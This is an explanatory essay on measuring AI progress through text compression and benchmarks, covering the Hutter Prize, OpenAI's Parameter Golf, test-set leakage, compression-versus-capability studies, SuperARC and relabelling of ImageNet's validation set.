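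A larger corpus is a better answer. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, would contain 60 TB of text, and 140 GB of parameters would add only about 0.2% to that. Developers who train a model in a single pass over such a corpus are already close to online coding, because they calculate the loss on each batch before the model learns from it. Adding up these losses would give the code length of the entire corpus. But comparing two models this way would require training them on the same text, and most developers keep their training data private. The contest would also need far more computing power than one processor core can supply in 50 hours. Hutter's answer is therefore a good defence of counting a model's size, though it supports the prize's current rules less well.

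### A size limit and unseen text

In March 2026, OpenAI started Parameter Golf, a contest that combined a size limit with a test on unseen text. Contestants had to fit their model's weights and training code into 16 MB and train the model in ten minutes on eight H100s, a powerful type of GPU. The score was the number of bits per byte on web pages from the public FineWeb collection, and contestants had to leave those pages out of their training data. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people took part, and most of them used AI coding agents.

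Unlike the Hutter Prize, Parameter Golf capped a model's size instead of adding it to the score. Contestants gained nothing by shrinking a model from 16 MB to 10 MB, and could use every spare byte to improve predictions. The blog post *Parameter Golf* reports that the best score fell from 1.2244 bits per byte, for OpenAI's starting model, to 1.0565 by the end of the contest. These scores aren't comparable with nncp's 0.86 on enwik9, because the text is different and nncp trains for days.

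The test used held-out text, but a mistake put much of it into the training data of several entries. These entries appeared shortly before the deadline, when the best score was 1.0576, and scored as low as 1.043. The test consisted of documents 0 to 49,999 of the collection, and training was supposed to start at document 50,000. Contestants had been copying a data-preparation script from one another that started at document 10,000 by default, so these entries were trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents, in most cases without the contestants knowing.

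The leaked entries were only about 0.015 bits per byte better than the clean ones. A 16 MB model that trains for ten minutes can probably memorise little, so the size limit may have kept the effect small. With a model thousands of times larger, the same mistake could have made the results worthless.

Other entries had scores below 1.0 because of errors in the calculation. One program read the next token before predicting it, and another used probabilities that added up to more than 1. Neither error could produce a valid score in an enwik9 contest, where a decoder has to restore the file. A decoder can't read a token it has not yet recovered, and arithmetic coding can't assign more than the whole interval between 0 and 1. Parameter Golf calculated code lengths with a formula, without producing a compressed file, so reviewers had to find these errors by reading the code.

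The organisers allowed a model to keep learning during the test, provided it was scored on each piece of text before training on it. This is online coding again, except that the model is already trained when the test begins.

### Text written after training

Researchers can also test a model on text written after its developers finished collecting training data. Valmeekam and colleagues did this on a small scale by testing LLaMA-7B on a newly released book. But a book and an encyclopedia differ in style as well as age, so the model's worse result on the book can't be attributed entirely to memorisation.

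Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same kinds of text throughout. They saved monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles from January 2017 to November 2023, along with news stories, computer code and scientific papers, and measured how well 14 language models compressed each month's text. LLaMA's training data ended in about 2020, and Llama 2's in September 2022. The two models compressed Wikipedia text from before 2020 about equally well. On later text, LLaMA's performance fell quickly, while Llama 2's declined only gradually. On BBC news, each model's performance dropped sharply for text published after its own cutoff.

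These drops show that the date of a text matters, but memorisation is only one possible reason. News stories from 2022 contain names and events that didn't exist in 2020, and a model that had memorised nothing would also predict them less accurately. The method may understate the effect of memorisation on Wikipedia. The articles grew from an average of 55,000 characters to 61,000, so a model tested on a 2023 version could still be predicting mostly sentences it was trained on.

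Gwern's proposal avoids this problem by testing systems only on edits that people make to Wikipedia after the submission date, which nobody could have memorised. Contestants would submit a finished system of any size, and the organisers would run it on a fixed amount of hardware to predict the edits. Gwern also expects the edits to test knowledge better than a frozen file does, because a system would have to judge which facts will go out of date and which topics will grow.

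The organisers would show every system the current champion's prediction before each step, so that contestants don't spend money relearning what others have already learned. A system's score would be the number of bits it saved compared with the champion, so copying the champion would earn nothing.

The proposal has three weaknesses. Each month's edits would be a new test, so scores from different months couldn't be compared unless the organisers reran the old systems. Companies would have to hand over models they now keep on their own servers. Some new edits contain old text, as when an editor pastes in a paragraph from an out-of-copyright book, which a model may have memorised.

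### Hidden files

Contest organisers can also keep existing data secret. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 117 compressors on sixteen files for the University of Aveiro's data compression contest. Contestants had eight of the files from the start, including English Wikipedia text, C source code, protein sequences and raw astronomical images. The organisers kept the other eight secret, most of which were different examples of the same kinds of data. Decompressors could be no larger than 1 MB, so they couldn't contain a large pretrained model.

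The entry G7-V10 shows why hidden files were used. File D contained output from a random number generator, which an ordinary compressor can't shrink because the numbers have no visible pattern. G7-V10 tried a common generator with all 65,536 starting values, or seeds, from 0 to 65,535. One seed reproduced the entire file, so the program stored only the generator's name, the seed and the length, which took 14 bytes. The same method failed on the hidden file L, which came from a generator with a different seed.

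This was not quite cheating, because G7-V10 found the short program behind file D, which is what a perfect compressor should do in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Counting the decompressor's size would not have exposed it, since the code for trying out seeds is very short. But the discovery was useless for almost any other file. G7-V10 came fourth by total size over all sixteen files, ahead of the widely used compressor lzma. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried both on four large files from outside the contest, lzma did better, at 4.62 bits per byte to G7-V10's 4.72.

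Hutter decided against a secret test file for enwik9 because "a grain of doubt will always remain" about whether it had leaked. Text and pictures are often copied across the internet, so the contents of a secret file may already be public. The file also stops being secret once its owners publish it for others to check.

### New photographs for ImageNet

Counting a program's size against its score would give ImageNet almost no protection from memorised answers. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes just under ten bits, so the answers to all 50,000 validation images, listed in order, fit into about 62 kilobytes. Any useful image classifier is much larger, so under this rule it would score worse than a program that contained only the answers. Testers therefore have to rely on photographs that the system has not seen. The competition's unpublished test labels were meant for this purpose, but most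 researchers use the public validation images instead.

Even if a classifier has never trained on the public images, its design might suit only those images. For years, thousands of researchers have tried designs and kept the ones that scored well on the same 50,000 images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images, ten for each class. They repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate pictures from Flickr, one of the original sources, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of them showed a given class. The share of workers who selected a picture is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original validation images, so that the researchers could choose new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

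Every classifier did worse on the new images, most by between 11 and 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A classifier that was one point better than another on the old images was on average about 1.1 points better on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old images, the more recent classifiers should have lost the most, and their advantage should have shrunk. These results are good evidence that years of repeated testing had not made ImageNet unreliable for ranking classifiers, even though the scores overstated their accuracy on new images.

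The size of the drop depended heavily on how the researchers chose the pictures. They built two more versions from the same candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average in one version, and rose by about 2 points in the other, which used the most frequently selected pictures.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical error. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the selection frequencies were rough estimates. If seven out of ten workers select a picture, the true share among all workers might be 60% or 80%. The Flickr candidates included many poor matches, so a new picture with seven votes was more likely to have a true share of 60% than 80%. The original images had already passed a vote, so their true shares tended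 to be higher for the same number of votes. The new pictures were therefore harder than their frequencies suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) complicates this explanation. The researchers trained five people to recognise the 1,000 classes, and counted any correct name for an object in the image as a right answer. The five were equally accurate on the old and new images, while every classifier did worse on the new ones. If the new images are harder, they are harder for classifiers but not for trained people. The selection frequencies came from workers without this training, so they may partly measure how easily an untrained person recognises the class, but this doesn't explain why the classifiers had the same trouble.

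ImageNetV2 tested classifiers that had learned from ImageNet's training images. It is less useful for testing a multimodal model trained on pictures from across the web, because it has been public since 2019 and may be in the training data. A tester today would need photographs taken after the model's developers finished collecting its training data, and would have to match the difficulty of the old photographs more closely than Recht and colleagues did. Otherwise, a drop of ten points could mean that the model had memorised the old photographs, or only that the new ones were harder.

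## Whether better compression shows greater intelligence

When Orav and Knoll cut the Hutter Prize record from 112.6 to 110.8 million bytes in 2024, the size rule ensured that they had not simply moved the text into the program. Marcus Hutter and Matt Mahoney believe that a gain like this is also progress towards artificial intelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. A program that predicts text better can store it in a smaller file.
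2. Predicting human text well takes knowledge and understanding.
3. Enwik9 is a fair sample of human knowledge.
4. Good prediction is the main ingredient of good action, and intelligence is the ability to act well.

If all four claims are true, a smaller total should mean a smarter system. The link between prediction and file size is a mathematical fact. Hutter has proved a theorem about prediction and action, though it covers less than the argument needs. The claims about understanding and enwik9 are empirical.

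### From prediction to action

Hutter's theorem concerns an agent in an unknown environment. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Hutter assumes only that a computer could simulate the environment. In Mahoney's summary, the agent does best by guessing that the environment runs on the shortest program consistent with everything the agent has observed. Finding that program is the same problem as compressing the observations as far as possible. This ideal agent is known as AIXI.

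Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the shortest description of arbitrary data. Hutter's restricted version considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and needs time proportional to t × 2ˡ. When l is 100, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

The theorem describes perfect compression of an agent's own experience. It doesn't imply that the better of two imperfect encyclopedia compressors would also act better. AIXI has to plan as well as predict, while an enwik9 compressor has no goals and takes no actions.

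File size also gives no extra weight to the predictions that matter most for action. Suppose a program has read "this mushroom is" and gives "edible" and "poisonous" a probability of one half each. Encoding the correct word then takes one bit. Encoding eight digits of a revision number takes about 27 bits if the program has found no pattern in them. A program could therefore save more bits by finding a pattern in revision numbers than by learning which mushrooms are poisonous.

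### From prediction to understanding

Mahoney argues that a perfect model of human text would pass Turing's imitation game. If a program knows the probability of every possible string, it can work out the probability of any answer a to a question q:

P(a | q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

For example, if a question has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the same question followed by "blue" has a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the program should answer "blue" 60% of the time. If its probabilities match those of human writers, its answers will too, and the judge will be unable to tell it from a human. Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one language model. Dropping this assumption helps the program, because a judge who expects people to differ will excuse small differences.

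This is a good argument about a perfect model, but every real program is imperfect. Two programs could have the same total on enwik9 even though one is weak on facts and the other on punctuation. Mahoney writes "That is not known" about whether the benchmark will lead to AI, and he treats building a language model as a separate problem from making one useful for a particular purpose.

The premise about enwik9 is also open to doubt. The Hutter Prize organisers estimate that the file contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has. That estimate concerns quantity, but the mix of knowledge is unusual. An encyclopedia has thousands of articles on American towns and very little conversation, and its editors seldom write down what every reader already knows. Mahoney accepts that people can't learn to swim or to recognise a particular face from text, but doubts that any test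 in words could reveal the lack of such skills. A contestant in Turing's game may therefore not need them, but a claim of general intelligence should cover skills such as recognising what a photograph shows.

The organisers refuse to give contestants a free database of background knowledge because they think a clever program should be able to extract one from Wikipedia. If that proved impossible, they write, enwik9 would not be a representative sample and larger sources would be needed. Outside knowledge has already helped one winning entry, since Orav and Knoll ordered the enwik9 articles with a commercial model trained on other data. Someone might still find an equally good order using enwik9 alone.

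### What the twelve missing words require

The organisers support the claim about understanding with a passage on markup languages from which they removed twelve words. The gaps differ in what a reader needs to fill them, so they give the claim only mixed support.

| What the reader needs | Missing words |
|---|---|
| Matching strings elsewhere in the passage | "HTML" and "XML" before "documents"; "character" before "entity" |
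| Grammar and general sense | "character", "represented", "two" |
| The subject of the passage | "reference", "references" |
| Expertise in markup languages | "SGML", "attribute", "values", "character" |

Pattern matching alone can fill only three of the twelve gaps, which supports the organisers. But the organisers chose which words to remove, and most of the passage's other words are easier. Their reader can also see the text on both sides of each gap, while a compressor usually works from left to right. When it has to predict "two" in "there are two types", it hasn't yet processed the list, so it can't count the types and must already have the number or guess it. After "two", it can predict that the list will stop after the second item.

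Knowledge of a subject saves only a little on any one word. A program without that knowledge might give "two" a probability of 1/4, which takes 2 bits to encode. A program with it might give "two" a probability of 0.95, which takes 0.07 bits. Saving a million bytes this way would take about four million such words. Enwik9 is long enough to contain that many, so knowledge does improve compression. But the file also has about 20 million opening square brackets, and a program that encoded each of them in 0.4 fewer bits would save the same million bytes.

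### How context mixing works

The latest Hutter Prize winner, fx2-cmix, predicts the text one bit at a time by combining the predictions of many small models, a method called context mixing. One model might predict from the last three characters, another from the last two words, and another from what followed the same long string when it last appeared. According to the program's output, fx2-cmix uses 461 models.

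Each model gives a probability pᵢ that the next bit is 1. A part of the program called a mixer converts each probability to a score, sᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), which is zero for a probability of 0.5 and grows with the model's confidence. It multiplies each score by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and converts the sum back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))

After the true bit y arrives, the mixer changes each weight by η × sᵢ × (y − p), where η is a small number that sets the learning speed.

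For example, two models with weights of 0.5 might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their scores are 2.20 and 0.41, and the mixed probability is 0.79. With η at 0.1, the new weights depend on the true bit:

| True bit | Weight of the model that gave 0.9 | Weight of the model that gave 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.509 |
| 0 | 0.327 | 0.468 |

The confident model gains more when it is right and loses much more when it is wrong. Mixers can also keep separate weights for different contexts, so the program relies on one model inside a table and another in ordinary prose. As in other online coding, the weights take up no space in the file.

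A program built this way can predict well even if no single part of it represents what an article is about. Fraser compares it to a simpler version of a neural network. Most of the small models do little more than record what followed a given context.

### What fx2-cmix changed

Orav and Knoll reordered the articles to make the text easier for their program to predict. As *fx2-cmix* explains, they reduced the commercial model's list of 1,024 numbers for each article to a single number, sorted the articles by it and grouped neighbours. Finally, they moved certain kinds of page, such as those for images, to the end by hand. Because similar articles are side by side, the program has often just processed names and phrases that appear again in the next article.

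The program also replaces common words with short codes, using a dictionary of 44,515 words. This and other format changes shrink the text to 934 million bytes before the main compression starts. The codes hide the words' spelling from the small models, so the new version translates them back into words as it goes and keeps the plain text alongside the codes.

With the plain words available, the program can use simple grammar. It strips endings, so that "ruler" and "rulers" count as the same word, and it labels articles, conjunctions, prepositions and linking adverbs. It also keeps several histories of recent words. One contains every word in the current sentence. Another continues to the end of the paragraph but leaves out words such as "and" and "the", so looking two words back gives a model more information about the topic. Orav and Knoll credit the new word classes with large improvements.

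These changes reflect an understanding of language, but much of that understanding came from people. Orav and Knoll worked out that conjunctions reveal little about a topic, and a separate model identified similar articles. The finished program applies these results. Mahoney had expected contestants to avoid this kind of work. He wrote in 2006 that researchers had tried and failed for fifty years to write knowledge into programs by hand, so contestants would find it easier to write programs that learn from text. The program nncp, which leads Mahoney's own list, fits this expectation better because its network learns during compression, but hand-made features still win under the Hutter Prize's limits on computing.

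### Whether the gains come from formatting

Fraser argues that nobody knows whether the winning systems are learning syntax, meaning or only formatting, and that they often exploit the structure of XML and the conventions of English Wikipedia. Fraser also thinks that deep understanding may not be worth adding. A program that followed an argument over several paragraphs would need a lot of extra machinery and might save few bits, because most of Wikipedia is fairly predictable without it.

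In their FAQ, the organisers answer similar objections. They write that tables, links and tags are human products too, and that the rest of the file still makes compression a hard problem. They describe any tuning to enwik9 as "just a tailoring towards exceeding human performance in human environments". To the objection that exact compression wastes effort on typing errors, they reply that enwik9 contains few, that all contestants face the same ones, and that some errors carry information. For example, typists who confuse "y" and "z" probably use a particular country's keyboard, and a program that detected this could predict more of their errors.

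The reply about errors is convincing but limited. If every program needs the same extra bits for unpredictable noise, the ranking doesn't change. Mahoney similarly estimates that recording which of 1,000 equally good wordings a writer chose takes only about 10 bits.

Unlike noise, formatting is something a program can get better at predicting. Mahoney found that most compressors did about equally well with and without the markup, which implies that markup takes up a large part of the compressed file. If it makes up about 28% of fx2-cmix's output, as it does of the original, it accounts for about 31 million bytes. A contestant could then match Orav and Knoll's entire gain by compressing only the markup about 6% further, without predicting English any better.

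Testers could settle this by running an old and a new record-holder on enwik9, recording how many bits each uses for every character, and adding up the bits saved separately for tags, common words, names and facts. The organisers would have good evidence for their premise if the new program saved bits mostly on words like "SGML", but Fraser would be right if it saved them mostly on brackets.

### Evidence from large language models

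Large language models offer a more direct check, because testers can measure both how well they compress text and how well they answer questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this with 31 public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They collected about 100 million characters each of recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and measured each model's bits per character on this text. They compared these figures with the models' scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning.

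Average score fell almost in a straight line as average bits per character rose. The Pearson correlation between them was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. Predictions of the average score from this line were typically off by about 3 percentage points. Two models with unusual designs also fitted the pattern in coding, so it didn't depend on all the models having the same architecture.

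However, the correlation depended on how well the text matched the skill being tested. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematical scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. For a benchmark based on examinations, using textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. Compression of an encyclopedia would probably be a good guide to factual knowledge and a worse one to programming ability.

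Huang and colleagues also left out model size, reasoning that it becomes negligible when a model compresses enough text. On their 330 million characters, the 140 GB of a model with 70 billion parameters would add about 3,400 bits per character, while the text encoded with its predictions takes around one bit per character or less. A ranking by total size would put the smallest models first, although larger ones usually do better on the benchmarks. The study therefore supports log loss on unseen text, but not the Hutter Prize's total, as a measure of how capable these models are.

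### Later tests of the correlation

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later repeated the coding comparison with several newer models and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They thought that the earlier benchmarks, all in Python, were too narrow, and that some developers had trained their models on material that inflated the scores.

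They built a broader test with several programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. For the compression measure, they used code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended. They also gave each model a little extra training on how to format its answers, which mattered a great deal for some models. On one benchmark, the testers could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers before this training, and from only one afterwards.

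With these changes the correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was now between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. On this curve, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw a straight line because they had looked at only one end of the curve. They chose the logarithm after trying both versions on their data, so the exact shape needs confirmation on other models. The empty answers are also relevant to Hutter's premise about action, because a model could predict code well and still fail at the task until someone taught it how to present an answer.

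Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, penalized 56 open models for the computation they use rather than for their size. Their score divides the bits a model saves per token by the logarithm of the number of calculations it makes per token. Doubling the calculations adds only 1 to the divisor, which is usually above 30, so this penalty is far lighter than the Hutter Prize's. Large and small models from the same series scored nearly the same, partly because Yuan and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the savings to make the scores level. They also found strong biases towards particular languages, so a ranking based on English text might not hold for Chinese.

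*Compression Hacking* (2025) found a larger difference between comparisons within a family of models and comparisons across families. Its basic measure of compression correlated with ability at 0.83 or more within each family, but at only 0.445 across all the models. The measure is based on the geometry of a model's internal representations, not file size, so the result is only indirect evidence about enwik9. It is still a reason to be careful about comparing very different systems by a single measure of compression.

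### Why the correlation does not carry over to cmix

The systems in these studies are much more like one another than like cmix. All of them are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of varied text, and more parameters and better training data improve both their predictions and their answers. A correlation across such models doesn't show that every method of improving compression would also improve the answers. Similarly, schoolchildren who are quick at arithmetic probably tend to get good marks in mathematics, but a pocket calculator can't write a proof even though it does arithmetic faster than any of them.

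The measurements also differ. Huang and colleagues tested trained models on new text, while the fx2-cmix total includes the extra bytes needed while the program learns from nothing. Huang and colleagues also excluded models that developers had fine-tuned to answer requests, because such models no longer predict arbitrary text in the same way. Fine-tuning can make a model more useful as an assistant while making it worse at compressing web pages.

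Testers could check whether compressors such as cmix answer questions better as they compress better. For one multiple-choice benchmark, Huang and colleagues showed the models only the question and took the answer to which each model gave the highest probability. Similarly, after fx2-cmix has processed enwik9, a tester could give it a question, measure how many bits each possible answer would add, and choose the answer that adds the fewest, allowing for differences in length. The argument from compression would gain some direct support if successive record-holders answered more questions correctly, and would be seriously weakened if they stayed close to chance while their totals fell.

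### Random programs in place of Wikipedia

Mahoney's *Generic Compression Benchmark* (2008) tests compression on the output of one million random Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, instead of on encyclopedia text. Each machine runs for at most 256 steps and produces a string of up to 256 bits. Together the strings make a file of about 6.5 million bytes. A tester can generate a new file from a new random seed, so memorising an old one does not help.

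The design comes from the theory behind AIXI, in which an intelligent agent should cope with environments generated by random programs, with shorter programs being more likely. Mahoney could only approximate this because some programs never stop, and nobody can identify all of them in advance. Shane Legg also proved that strings that only complex programs can predict take impractically long to generate. The time limit keeps the test usable but excludes the hardest cases.

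Scores are relative to a compressor called ppmonstr, which scores 1, and lower is better. Zip scores 1.31. The best result, from 2009, is 0.875, and every score below 0.92 depends on an extra step that rearranges this generator's output before compression. That step improves ppmonstr's score from 1 to 0.898. Contestants didn't need to know the seed, because knowing how the generator produces its strings was enough. Fresh data therefore prevented memorisation but not tuning, and the test no longer had any connection with human knowledge.

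### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. It gives a model a short sequence and asks for a formula or program that reproduces the sequence exactly. A model that has found the rule should be able to write a formula or program simpler than the sequence.

The main test uses 100 binary sequences and sorts the correct answers into three kinds. For the sequence 010010, a model could simply print the digits, or it could list the positions of the 1s, which are 2 and 5. It could also give a rule, such as "write a 1 at every third place, starting from the second". The score is:

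φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that give a rule, a list of positions and a copy, respectively. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and increases as the answers become simpler relative to the sequences. A model that always gave a correct and very simple rule would score close to 1, while one that only copied could score at most 0.01.

| System | Rule | List of positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
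|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 language models got every sequence wrong, including some of the newest, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at finding rules while improving on tests designed around people. In a separate experiment, three models built for forecasting tried to predict the last digit of simple, highly structured binary sequences. Lag-Llama succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other two did little better than chance.

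*New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, an announcement from King's College London, quotes Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor at Goldsmiths, calling the arguments about the limits of language models "compelling". Hector Zenil, who led the research, is at King's, and the results leave room for more doubt than Bishop's comment suggests.

A score of zero is lower than a model would get by copying out the digits, which the older and smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini did every time. The newer models may have tried to find real rules and failed, or they may have misunderstood the task. The researchers deliberately used the simplest possible prompt and gave no examples. Trying several prompts, including one that allowed copying as a last resort, would help show whether the models could not find rules or misunderstood the task.

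The choice of sequences also affects the result. Language models did considerably better on sequences of whole numbers, but the researchers left these out of the main ranking because the models had probably memorised familiar examples. Memorisation may explain the better results, but models might also reason better about numbers than about strings of 0s and 1s. Testing them on new whole-number sequences, generated from rules that appear in no reference work, could distinguish the two explanations.

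The perfect score in the top row is not an independent result, because the researchers also use the method that earned it to measure how complex the answers are. They write that the method would achieve this score "by design". It divides a sequence into short blocks and looks up each one in a table, which they compiled by running a very large number of tiny programs. For short sequences, the table already contains much of what the test requires. The Hutter Prize would count such a table towards the size of an entry, but SuperARC leaves it out of the score.

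## What ImageNet accuracy measures

A system's ImageNet accuracy depends on how the dataset's builders chose the labels as well as on what the system can recognise. The builders had to supply a label for each photograph, whereas the enwik9 file already contains the true next character for every prediction.

### How a photograph got its label

Each picture's provisional label was the search query that had found it, such as "whippet", and Mechanical Turk workers only had to confirm or reject that label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the workers never had to choose between labels and didn't know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who saw one breed labelled as another would probably accept the label.

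The builders also told workers to ignore any other objects in the picture. If a photograph contained both a desk and a computer mouse, its label was whichever one the builders had searched for.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

For each image, a classifier scores all 1,000 class names and ranks them. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose recorded label comes first in the ranking. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose recorded label is among the first five.

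The competition's organisers allowed five guesses because they could afford to label only one kind of object per picture. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The picture doesn't show which of the two was labelled, but a system with five guesses can name both. The organisers also tried top-1 accuracy, and a measure that counted confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

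Allowing five guesses makes some distinctions too easy. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that can recognise a turtle but can't tell one species from another can list all five and always be right. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured how far off top-1 and top-5 accuracy are. Three of them reviewed every first choice that 72 classifiers had made on about 40,000 pictures, and accepted any name that fitted. By this standard, top-1 accuracy was too low by a median of 8.9 percentage points, and top-5 was too high by 7.4. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

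Top-1 is now the usual measure. Unlike the log loss on enwik9, it takes no account of confidence.

### Right answers marked wrong

Shankar and colleagues reviewed an ImageNet photograph of a groom in a suit and bow tie and a woman in a gown, with a picket fence in the background. The photograph is labelled "picket fence", so top-1 accuracy counts "groom", "suit", "bow tie" and "gown" as errors, even though all four are ImageNet classes and more obvious answers.

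Some classes overlap, although the organisers tried to prevent it. An African elephant with tusks also fits "tusker", a separate class for any animal with visible tusks. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the laptop training images. It labelled 36% of them "laptop" and 45% "notebook". WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, which already had their own class.

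Other labels are wrong. The workers saw "tiger cat" defined as a domestic cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains South American wild cats and many tigers, which have their own class. OpenCLIP identified almost a quarter of the tiger cat training images as tigers. The "canoe" class has mostly canoes in its training images but only kayaks in its validation images, so a system that knew exactly what a canoe is would find none in the validation images.

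### ReImageNet

Researchers have corrected the validation labels several times, including in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The second paper estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong. In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, for which they relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch.

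The seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, received training. They included dog enthusiasts and car buffs but no wildlife experts. Each annotator worked on groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes to a group, so that someone labelling one kind of snake had similar kinds in mind. The annotators looked through a class's pictures before writing its definition. The class "ear, spike", for example, nominally means a spike of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn on the cob and other forms of maize.

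The annotators then drew a box around each object and named it. For every picture, one model proposed up to five boxes and another suggested twenty class names with example photographs. The annotators could ignore these suggestions, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may still have influenced the answers.

The researchers had expected to write the labelling rules once, but kept having to revise them. At first they asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how closely each person looked. The researchers then changed the rule to cover only objects that people notice when they first see the picture. They also decided that a toy gun counts as a gun but is marked as an imitation. A second round of checking, this time with suggestions from multimodal models, was still under way when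 they published.

| Valid classes in the picture | Images | Original label valid | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31,448 | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 16,666 | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | 1,886 | 0 | 1,886 |
| Total | 50,000 | 43,964 | 6,036 |

About 12% of the original labels are therefore wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% show nothing on the list.

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found only five wrong labels, or 0.3%. The builders collected the test and validation images together and divided them at random, so the two sets should have nearly the same true error rate. Many of the errors are hard to see, which probably explains much of the difference. One snake labelled a Saharan horned viper is really a sidewinder, and the two species look almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed the error by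 tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

The measured rate of wrong labels also depends on who judges them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* with those from ReImageNet. Among images the annotators were sure about, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to the older study. The two studies agreed for only 86% of the images on whether the original label was right. Another team might well get a rate several percentage points above or below 12%, but 0.3% is much too low.

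### Results on the old and new labels

Volkov and colleagues tested ten systems against both sets of labels. Under the new labels, an answer is correct if it matches any valid class in the picture. They left out images with no valid class.

| System | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal model | 71.0% | 77.0% |
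| Gemma 4 | Multimodal model | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP2-g | Matches pictures to text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised classifier | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 91.3% | 91.4% |

A supervised classifier has trained on ImageNet's own labelled pictures. The multimodal models answered in their own words, and the testers matched each answer to the closest class name. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

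Part of the improvement comes from the more lenient rule, which accepts any of a picture's valid labels. But the rule is the same for every system, and the multimodal models gain five or six points while EVA-02 gains almost nothing, so EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7.

EVA-02 even falls behind GPT-5.4 on pictures with a single valid class that the original label got wrong, naming the right class in 35.6% of them compared with GPT-5.4's 46.1%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same reversal in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, where EVA-02 ranked first of thirteen systems overall but twelfth on pictures of this kind.

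### Whether EVA-02 has learned the dataset's mistakes

New labels raise a system's score where it had given a true answer that the old label contradicted, and lower it where the system had agreed with a false label. Under the new labels, EVA-02 is right about roughly 1,400 pictures whose original label was wrong. Its total hardly rises, so it must lose almost as many pictures on which it had agreed with the false label.

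According to the new annotations, only 43,964 of the original labels in the full set of 50,000 name something in the picture. A system that gave only true answers could therefore match at most 87.9% of the labels, but EVA-02 matches 90.7%.

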